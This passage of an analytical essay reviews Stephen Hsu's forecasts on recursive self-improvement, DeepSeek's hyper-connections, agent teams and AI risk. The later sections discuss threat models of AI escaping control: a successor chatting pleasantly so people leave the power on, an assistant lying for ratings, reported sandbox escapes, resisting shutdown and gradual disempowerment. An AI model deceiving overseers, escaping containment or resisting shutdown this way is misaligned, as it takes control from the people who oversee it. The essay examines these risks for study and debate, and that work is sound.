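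The other is architecture. Hsu doubts that the transformer is close to the best possible design, and thinks a better one could be ten or a hundred times more efficient with the same computing power. Looking for it resembles research in physics or applied mathematics, because the researcher has to reason about how information flows through a network, propose a change and test it. So he watches models' skill in mathematics as an early sign of RSI. He imagines a model proposing a change to its own design, testing it in a small network of eight or ten billion parameters, and building it into the next version if the small network improves. The next version should then be better at proposing changes. Most of the ideas could be combinations of known tricks. Ten options for one part of a network, 20 for another and 30 for a third make 6,000 designs, more than the labs can try, but a model could pick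 out the promising ones. Hsu thought significant RSI was possible in "the next year or two".

In 2024 Hsu also believed that AGI needs new architectures, but he expected a long wait because he pictured people searching for them through billion-dollar training runs. He now pictures AI models doing the search without rest, using cheap runs.

### The hyper-connections example

Hsu's example of an improvement that a model might soon find for itself is manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which he said the Chinese company DeepSeek used in its V4 model. He described hyper-connections as side channels that let a layer leave information for a much later one. That is roughly right, but ordinary transformers already have one such channel. Each layer adds its result to a running vector and passes the sum on, so that early information can travel upwards unchanged:

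*x*_(*l*+1) = *x_l* + *F_l*(*x_l*)

Here *x_l* is the vector that enters layer *l*, and *F_l* is what the layer computes. Researchers at ByteDance proposed hyper-connections in 2024. They replace the single vector with several parallel ones, four in DeepSeek's version, and mix them at every layer with a matrix *A_l* that training sets:

*X_*(*l*+1) = *A_l X_l* + (what layer *l* adds)

A signal passing through a 60-layer network is therefore multiplied by 60 matrices in a row. If each matrix enlarges the signal by a factor of 1.1, it ends up about 300 times larger (1.1^60), and if each shrinks it to 0.9 of its size, less than 1/500 of it remains. The corrections sent back through the network during training grow or shrink in the same way, which makes training unstable. In *mHC: Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2025), Zhenda Xie and colleagues at DeepSeek measured amplification of up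 to about 3,000 times in a model with 27 billion parameters.

DeepSeek's remedy was to restrict the matrices. Hsu said that the squares of the entries in each row and column had to add up to one, but this is wrong, and such a rule would still let signals grow out of control. If every entry in a four-by-four matrix is ½, the squares in each row and column add up to one, but four signals of size 1 come out with size 2. After 60 layers they have grown by a factor of 2^60, about a billion billion. Xie's team instead requires that the entries are never negative and add up to one in every row and column. If all the entries are equal, each must be ¼, and signals of size 1 come out with size 1.

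The row rule makes each new vector a weighted average of the old ones, so values can't grow out of control on the way forward. The column rule does the same for the corrections on the way back. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so both limits still hold when layers are added. In practice, the software rescales the rows and then the columns 20 times, which satisfies both rules closely enough. The amplification fell from about 3,000 to about 1.6, and training took 6.7% longer.

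Hsu's broader point holds despite his slip. Mathematicians have known about matrices of this kind and the rescaling method for decades, and DeepSeek's achievement was to see that they would fix a known fault in a known design. Hsu expects models to find combinations of this sort.

### Small tests and large models

Small-scale experiments help only if their results carry over to large models. DeepSeek's results did, at least across the sizes tested. Xie's team compared models of 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters and found that the advantage shrank only slightly as the models grew. Often, results don't carry over. Yi Tay and colleagues at Google compared ten architectures in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) and found that the best design at one size was not always the best at another.

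An invented example shows how a small test can mislead. Suppose design A has prediction error *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is computing power as a multiple of the small test, and design B has error 1.1 × *C*^(−0.06). In the small test, B's error is 10% higher, so an automated researcher discards it. But B's error falls faster as computing power grows, and it drops below A's once *C* exceeds 1.1^100, or about 14,000.

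Something like this seems to have happened before. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Using small-scale experiments and a survey of the literature, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from the move to transformers from an older kind of network, an advantage that grows with computing power. This lends some support to Hsu's guess that a new architecture could bring another tenfold or hundredfold gain, but it casts doubt on his idea of finding one with eight-billion-parameter tests.

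It also makes mathematical skill a weaker sign of RSI. A proof checker can verify a proof within minutes, whereas a lab may need a large training run to find out whether an architecture is good. If thinking up and coding ideas takes 30% of a lab's time and waiting for experiments 70%, an AI that did the first part instantly would make the lab only about 1.4 times as fast. Hsu did add the condition that the labs have enough money, chips and power.

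### Teams of agents

Hsu thinks AI can progress without better models, because many copies of one model may be able to do things that a single copy can't. He called this a possible "agentic phase transition", drawing on the physicist Philip Anderson's remark that "more is different", meaning that nobody could guess the behaviour of a large collection of atoms from the properties of one. He also compared it to the Manhattan Project, which needed theorists, specialists in shock waves and engineers, and produced something far beyond what any of them could have made alone.

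It is unknown whether such a jump exists. Hsu cited a talk by OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who pointed out that standard tests do not measure what large teams of agents can do, since running a team for a long time on every question is slow and expensive. Scores seem to keep rising steadily as agents get more time and feedback, but a phase transition would be a sharper change. Hsu expected to know much more by the summer of 2027.

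Teams also use millions of word fragments on one job, so price matters. Hsu noted that most of the recent growth on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had come from cheap Chinese models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2. He cautioned that American models might cost five or ten times as much per word fragment, so their makers could still be collecting most of the money. Even so, he warned investors that OpenAI might be worth $300 billion when it goes public, rather than the reported $1 trillion, though he didn't say how likely that was.

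### How the forecasts have fared

Hsu's worst forecast was about demand for Nvidia's chips. In 2023 engineers were learning to store each parameter with fewer digits, a technique called quantisation. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 shrinks a model with seven billion parameters from 14 gigabytes to 3.5, small enough for a phone. Hsu said that this trend "may totally destroy" the expected demand for Nvidia's chips and that it might be a good time to take some profits, though he had no strong conviction that the shares were overpriced. Nvidia was then worth about a trillion dollars, and in October 2025 it passed five trillion. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Quantisation made each answer cheaper, but people then asked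 for far more answers. Ryan had anticipated this in the same conversation, saying that the world might need millions of the chips if every business ran a hundred LLMs per employee in the background.

The call-centre forecast has not come true so far. In January 2024, after a trip to Manila to show his company SuperFocus's product to outsourcing firms, Hsu wrote in *SuperFocus, AI, and Philippine Call Centers* (2024) that an AI tsunami was heading for the Philippines, closer to 600 feet high than 6. The industry employed 1.8 million people that year and accounted for 8.2% of the country's GDP, according to AMRO, an economic research organisation for the region. Fortune reported that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, had found that employment rose every year from 2016 through 2025 in the Philippine trade association's data. Nusca (2026) gave the latest total as 2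 million.

The tsunami Hsu predicted may be late, though he set no date for it. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, October 2026) put worldwide call center employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, with the decline starting in rich countries. By July 2024 Hsu was saying that companies would adopt such systems "much slower than people think", and he described the loss of half the Philippine call center jobs within five years only as a possibility. The figures fit this slower forecast better.

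Hsu was right about the direction of AI progress in mathematics but too cautious about its speed. In the summer of 2026 he expected models to become as useful to a professor as a very good graduate student or postdoc. He said they had not yet produced a completely new idea, so they were clearly not as good as the best mathematicians. Even the most celebrated result that a model had found without human help, on Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, looked to him like a combination of techniques from two distant fields. That October, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. In November, the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder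 counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

No graduate student does that. A count of solved problems cannot show whether any of these proofs contains a wholly new idea, and Hsu sympathises with the mathematician Terence Tao's suggestion that human research also mostly recombines known ideas. But if recombining known ideas is enough to settle a third of the best-known open problems, the lack of wholly new ideas is a poor reason to rank models below the best mathematicians.

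It is not yet clear whether the forecast of recursive self-improvement (RSI) is right. Hsu would take it as a sign of RSI if models improved faster and faster. Google DeepMind saw no such acceleration in October, Decrypt (October 2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. This supports Hsu's view that code was never the bottleneck. Then, in an interview published on 29 November, the DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called RSI a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International (November 2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. His remark is weaker evidence than a measured index, but the two are compatible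 if AI's help has so far only kept progress at its usual rate, or if things changed in the autumn.

The AI Futures Project expects more than Hsu did, and sooner. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), it thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Hsu's "year or two" runs to the summer of 2028, so the dates overlap, but he was forecasting significant RSI activity, possibly with people still involved, which is a much easier milestone to reach. The philosopher Toby Ord is more sceptical. In an interview with Wiblin, he gave 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world or at least double the pace of science, though he could not rule it out within nine months. He also argued that even if RSI produced an extraordinarily intelligent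 system inside a data centre, it might not be able to transform the economy straight away.

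## How seriously does Hsu take catastrophic risk and the alignment problem?

Hsu thinks that machines will eventually run things on Earth, and that nobody can guarantee they will treat people well. He is still more excited than afraid. Most of his comments on existential risk (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) come from conversations where he is questioning someone else. He often argues a side to see how a guest will answer, so his questions don't reliably show what he believes.

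### What Hsu has said about the odds

In the 2023 conversation with his three SuperFocus engineers, Hsu argued the case of the "doomers", people who think AI may well destroy humanity. He described a world perhaps ten years away in which AI has a reliable memory and can plan, and some people use it to build a far more powerful successor that nobody understands. The successor chats pleasantly so that people leave the power on. One day it might cut off Latin America's power to free up electricity for a problem in number theory. Hsu asked Jordan, one of the engineers, whether there was a 10% chance of something going wrong, or at least 1%. Jordan hated giving a number but said 1 or 2%, and didn't think this justified halting work that might help with disease and climate change.

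Hsu gave no figure of his own for catastrophic risk and called such estimates "kind of like stupid", because the future is too complex. But he thought people would inevitably lose control of AI one day. He hoped the machines would "put us somewhere nice", or that people would merge with them.

In the May 2024 Manifold episode *Jaan Tallinn*, Hsu admitted that he was so excited by the pace of progress that he might be overlooking the long-term dangers. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, funds AI safety work and invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic. He called the largest training experiments completely reckless.

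Hsu came closest to estimating the probability that AI leads to disaster, or "p(doom)", in February 2026, when he interviewed Jesse Hoogland, who runs the AI safety organisation Timaeus. Hsu told Hoogland he didn't want a number from him, but Hoogland gave a range of 10 to 90%. After the formal interview, Hsu said, "my p doom is probably about the same as yours".

The range is too wide to support many conclusions. Almost any delay would be justified at 90%, but people could reasonably disagree at 10%. Hoogland's "doom" also includes futures in which a small population survives for a while, so these aren't probabilities of extinction alone. Even the low end, 10%, is well above Jordan's 1 or 2%, and Hsu agreed that it would be a significant risk.

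Hsu attributed the difference between himself and Hoogland to temperament. He grew up with terrible computers and used to fear that AI would get nowhere in his lifetime. He also thinks of advanced AI as a possible descendant, and says that he can't make his own son do what he wants either. Hoogland replied that some people become psychopaths, often after childhood trauma, and that nobody knows whether training does something similar to a model. Hsu said he fully supported safety research that made likeable descendants more probable.

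Hsu has become more pessimistic about AI itself. In 2024 he doubted that AI was close to wanting to escape. In his May 2026 interview with Tallinn, Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, he expected "a very alien intelligence" and thought that escaped AIs would very soon be running unnoticed in data centres.

### Could an AI escape human control?

Hoogland's argument starts from the fact that developers shape a model's goals through training rather than writing them in directly. Many different goals fit the same observed behaviour. For example, an assistant that cares about its users and one that cares only about high ratings would behave identically until a lie would earn a better rating. If a system with the wrong goal is also more capable than people, it has a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both help with almost any goal.

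In 2024, Hsu could imagine a person using AI to hack a data centre, but he questioned why the AI itself would want to escape and keep wanting to afterwards. Tallinn answered that the LLM need not want anything. When someone asks it for a dialogue between two characters, it works out what each character is trying to do, and one of those simulated agents could pursue a real goal. Hsu agreed that such an agent might copy the model elsewhere and prompt the copy to carry on. Tallinn admitted that he was speculating, but argued that nobody could rule it out.

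By May 2026 Tallinn thought there was evidence as well. He told Hsu that existing AIs had escaped in multiple cases from sandboxes, which are closed testing environments. He gave no details, and such escapes don't necessarily resolve Hsu's question about motive, because a model might leave a sandbox just to finish the task someone gave it.

Ryan, one of the SuperFocus engineers, answered the doomers by arguing that intelligence has diminishing returns in most areas. He said the mathematician John von Neumann would not have run a coffee shop ten times better than anyone else, so a superintelligent AI might not be able to talk a president into anything. Hsu agreed about manipulation but thought an engineered virus might still be possible.

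Rahul replied that there would be many superintelligent AIs, and that one good one could stop the others. Suppose there are ten, each with an independent 10% chance of going rogue. The chance that all ten do is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is about 65%. So Rahul's argument works only if the good AIs can stop a bad one in time, which would be hard with a virus. The risks also may not be independent, since models from different companies can share blind spots. Hsu did not pursue the argument, joking only that an AI from the United Arab Emirates would save the Middle East from the plague.

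People could also try to switch off an AI. Tallinn replied to Hsu that this works only while the AI depends on people for power and hardware. Once it can build and maintain its own infrastructure, he said, switching it off would be more like trying to switch off COVID.

In spring 2026 Hsu put a more modest case for caution to Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Hsu argued that even an optimist should admit some chance that people will fail to control a "machine god", just as nuclear weapons brought a new risk into the world. Delaying even a small risk of that kind, if people could do it, "might be wise". He objected to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) talking as if disaster were certain. Soares's case can sound less absolute in public. Bateman, who interviewed him for the Carnegie Endowment, summarised it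 as the claim that superintelligent AI could destroy all humans in our lifetimes.

Ngo thought Hsu's version understated the problem, because talk of a small risk assumes the world otherwise carries on as normal, whereas Ngo expects AI to transform it, for better or worse. The difference matters for policy because a government worried mainly about terrorists making bioweapons with AI might concentrate the technology in a few hands, which would also make it easier for an AI to take over. Hsu answered that he chose this framing for generals and people at Davos, who would dismiss anything stranger as fantasy, and that he was not claiming the probability was small.

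### Can anyone guarantee alignment?

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. In 2023 Hsu said he had told the people at MIRI that this was "not a solvable problem" when he first met them, more than ten years earlier. He argued that nobody can constrain a mind that is smarter than they are and whose behaviour they can't predict. He compared such a mind to a chaotic system, in which a tiny change at the start leads to a completely different outcome. He still thought engineers should try to nudge AI towards safety.

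Hsu's comparison with chaos proves less than he suggests, because engineers can sometimes put a firm limit on a system they can't predict. Nobody can predict the path of a frictionless double pendulum for long, but its starting energy sets a height that neither weight can exceed. Nobody has found a quantity like energy that would keep an AI model's behaviour within safe limits.

Hoogland described one way to look for such limits. When Hsu said, "We don't have any guarantees, man", Hoogland replied that there were at least weak statistical ones, and that theory might provide "asymptotic guarantees", an idea he credited to the researcher Geoffrey Irving. The approach has four steps:

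1. Choose a training method, such as debate, in which two AI instances argue for and against a claim and the more convincing one earns a reward.
2. Use game theory to prove that honest answers are the equilibrium, the point at which neither side could do better by changing its strategy.
3. Train the model with this method, knowing that it will get close to the equilibrium but never quite reach it.
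4. Use learning theory to estimate how far away it still is, and whether its remaining errors are random or follow a pattern.

The guarantee is asymptotic because it holds fully only in the limit of endless training. In practice, more computing power would buy more confidence.

The last step matters most. Suppose a model answers dishonestly 1% of the time. If these errors are random and independent, asking three times and taking the majority answer cuts the rate to about 0.03%. But if the model lies in exactly the 1% of cases where lying is to its advantage, which may also be the most important cases, it will lie all three times and the rate will stay at 1%.

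Hsu found the proposal plausible, but Hoogland's method does not remove his doubt about the long run, when AI may be beyond human understanding. A proof about debate needs a judge who can tell a good argument from a bad one, and people may not be able to do that for arguments far above their level. Researchers at Timaeus, which works on a related problem, make small changes to a network's parameters and watch how its behaviour changes, to learn how it might act in new situations. Hoogland said the theory behind this was incomplete and could not yet support strong claims about real systems.

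The two physicists also disagreed about how hard alignment will look in hindsight. Hoogland suspects it will turn out to be fairly simple. Hsu thinks that a universal learning algorithm might be simple, but that the range of possible minds is vast and few would care what an "ape circa 2030 wants out of life". Hoogland pointed out that LLMs learn from human writing, which gives them a model of human wishes to build on. But he worries that reinforcement learning may erode this human influence as it makes up a growing share of training.

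### Racing and pausing

Hsu and his guests mostly agree that competition makes a slowdown difficult. A company that waits may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't, and any company's leaders can tell themselves that the world is safer if they win. In *Dreamers and Doomers* (2026), Jeremy Nixon, co-founder of the San Francisco group house AGI House, told Hsu that OpenAI began this way, when Elon Musk helped start a rival to DeepMind because he feared what its co-founder Demis Hassabis would do with AGI. Hsu summed up the OpenAI founders' thinking as "we are nice", so AGI would be less threatening in their hands. Nixon called this reasoning broken, since OpenAI and later Anthropic sped up the race. Ngo told a colleague of Hsu's that each new lab had put more effort into safety than the one before and had also become better at pushing towards AGI.

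Safety research can also speed up the race. Hoogland's example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which came largely out of the safety community and helped turn text predictors into useful chatbots. The field is small, too. Tallinn estimated in May 2026 that the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and at most $1 billion on safety research.

In 2024 Hsu compared AI development to the nuclear arms race. Nuclear tests had killed Pacific Islanders and made whole areas unliveable, but governments continued until they decided that slowing down was in their own interest. He thought AI would be harder to slow because its dangers are more abstract. Tallinn replied that each new model uses up some of the time left but also makes politicians take the problem more seriously. Tallinn listed measures that stop short of a ban, including certified data centres, liability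 laws and a global off switch.

Two years later Tallinn could point to some restraint. Anthropic had delayed the general release of its Mythos model, and the heads of Anthropic and DeepMind had called for some kind of slowdown at Davos. Tallinn is an investor in Anthropic, so he has a reason to view its conduct favorably. Delaying one release is also much easier than halting development for months while rivals continue. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, called in 2023 for a six-month pause in work on the most advanced models, and the companies carried on. He said the institute had set a deadline partly to show that no pause is feasible without governments.

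About a year before he met Hoogland, Hsu led the Chinese side in a war game at London's Tate Modern. When laboratories in both countries announced self-improving AI, the two sides agreed to pause and inspect each other's labs. Hsu learned afterwards that the American team would have launched all its nuclear weapons if the Chinese had refused. The game is weak evidence about real governments, but it shows that a threat can lead to a pause as easily as trust can.

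After visiting Beijing and Shenzhen in 2026, Hsu reported that leading Chinese researchers took AGI less seriously than Americans do. He thought China's government might still find it easier to restrain its companies, because everyone there is used to regulation, but its leaders would first have to believe in the danger. Ngo sees no deep clash of interests between the two countries and worries more about divisions within each.

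None of this has led Hsu to call for a pause. He asks his guests whether humanity needs a "Butlerian Jihad", the revolt against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, but he himself has said only that delay might be wise. Ngo and Hoogland are also cautious about a pause. Ngo would welcome one if someone could design an authority strong enough to enforce it and hard to corrupt. Hoogland fears that a badly written law could cause permanent stagnation.

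### Losing control a little at a time

People could also lose control without any AI escaping or rebelling. If AI makes decisions faster and more cheaply than people do, companies and governments that rely on it will tend to beat those that don't. Each decision to hand over more control to AI can be sensible in itself, but together these decisions could leave people with hardly any influence. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment.

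Tallinn asked Hsu to imagine a company that automates one job after another until it replaces its chief executive. If enough companies do this, they may end up trading mainly with one another. Data centre companies then outbid farmers for land, and there is less and less economic reason to feed people who no longer work. Tallinn thought this exact sequence unlikely because it has so many steps, but found it easy to understand.

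In Ngo's political version, rival parties such as the Republicans and Democrats each bring AI into government to beat the other, and human oversight shrinks until AI sets most of the important policies. There might be no particular day on which humanity lost control. Hoogland added that even a well-aligned AI could erode human control by limiting people's choices for their own good, as a parent does.

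Hsu has not set out a full position on catastrophic risk, but he accepts much of the reasoning behind concern about it. He told Tallinn that markets follow their own logic, whatever Sam Altman or Elon Musk may want. Capital pays for technology, which brings in more capital, and Hsu thinks this loop is now producing superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Land predicted in the 1990s. Tallinn replied that societies have broken such loops before, citing human cloning, which could have been profitable but which people chose not to do.

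Hsu's own company, SuperFocus, has a small part in the process. In 2023 he described its goal as, in a sense, "removing the human from the loop". The stakes were low in his example of the microwave oven, because the customer can return it. A government would find it harder to take decisions back from AI once it had let its experienced officials go.

### The documentary and the question of neutrality

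Hsu recorded his 2026 interviews partly for a documentary about the San Francisco Bay Area in the last days before AGI. He first called it *Dreamers and Doomers* and later renamed it *Machine God*. He told Ngo he used that term for superintelligence because it was fun. Tallinn called "doomer" a horrible label, and Ngo complained that people adopt such labels as identities instead of thinking about the question.

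The idea for a film dates to at least 2024, when Hsu suggested a short feature about the Butlerian Jihad to Tallinn. He then realised that *The Terminator* had already made the point. In May 2026 he was still planning parts of the documentary, including an animation to explain recursive self-improvement. He wanted to help the average person understand why both enthusiasts and worriers see some chance of catastrophe.

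Hsu presses each guest with the other side's case. He gave his engineers the doomers' arguments, and he asked Hoogland whether something would have gone terribly wrong if "ape brains" were still running this part of the galaxy in a thousand years. With this approach, guests speak freely to him. Tallinn, for example, estimated that 10 to 15% of the people at the core of some big labs would welcome a successor to humanity. Viewers can also hear the best arguments from both camps on a subject where nobody has firm numbers.

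But Hsu is less neutral than this makes him look. He believes that nobody can solve alignment and that people will eventually lose control of AI, and his p(doom) is close to that of a safety researcher. Yet he still helps AI companies move faster, and he owes his audience a better explanation than "I'm just hardwired to be pretty positive". The page for Hoogland's episode, *AI DOOM*, has another recruitment notice for Hsu's friends at Mechanize. One of the advertised jobs is to build tests for misaligned behaviour, so the notice helps safety work as well as faster AI development.

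Hsu told Tallinn that the planned film would barely touch on economics, but gradual disempowerment happens largely through the economy, as people lose their jobs and then their bargaining power. Viewers who learn only about self-improving machines may not recognise the danger when it comes from a series of sensible business decisions.
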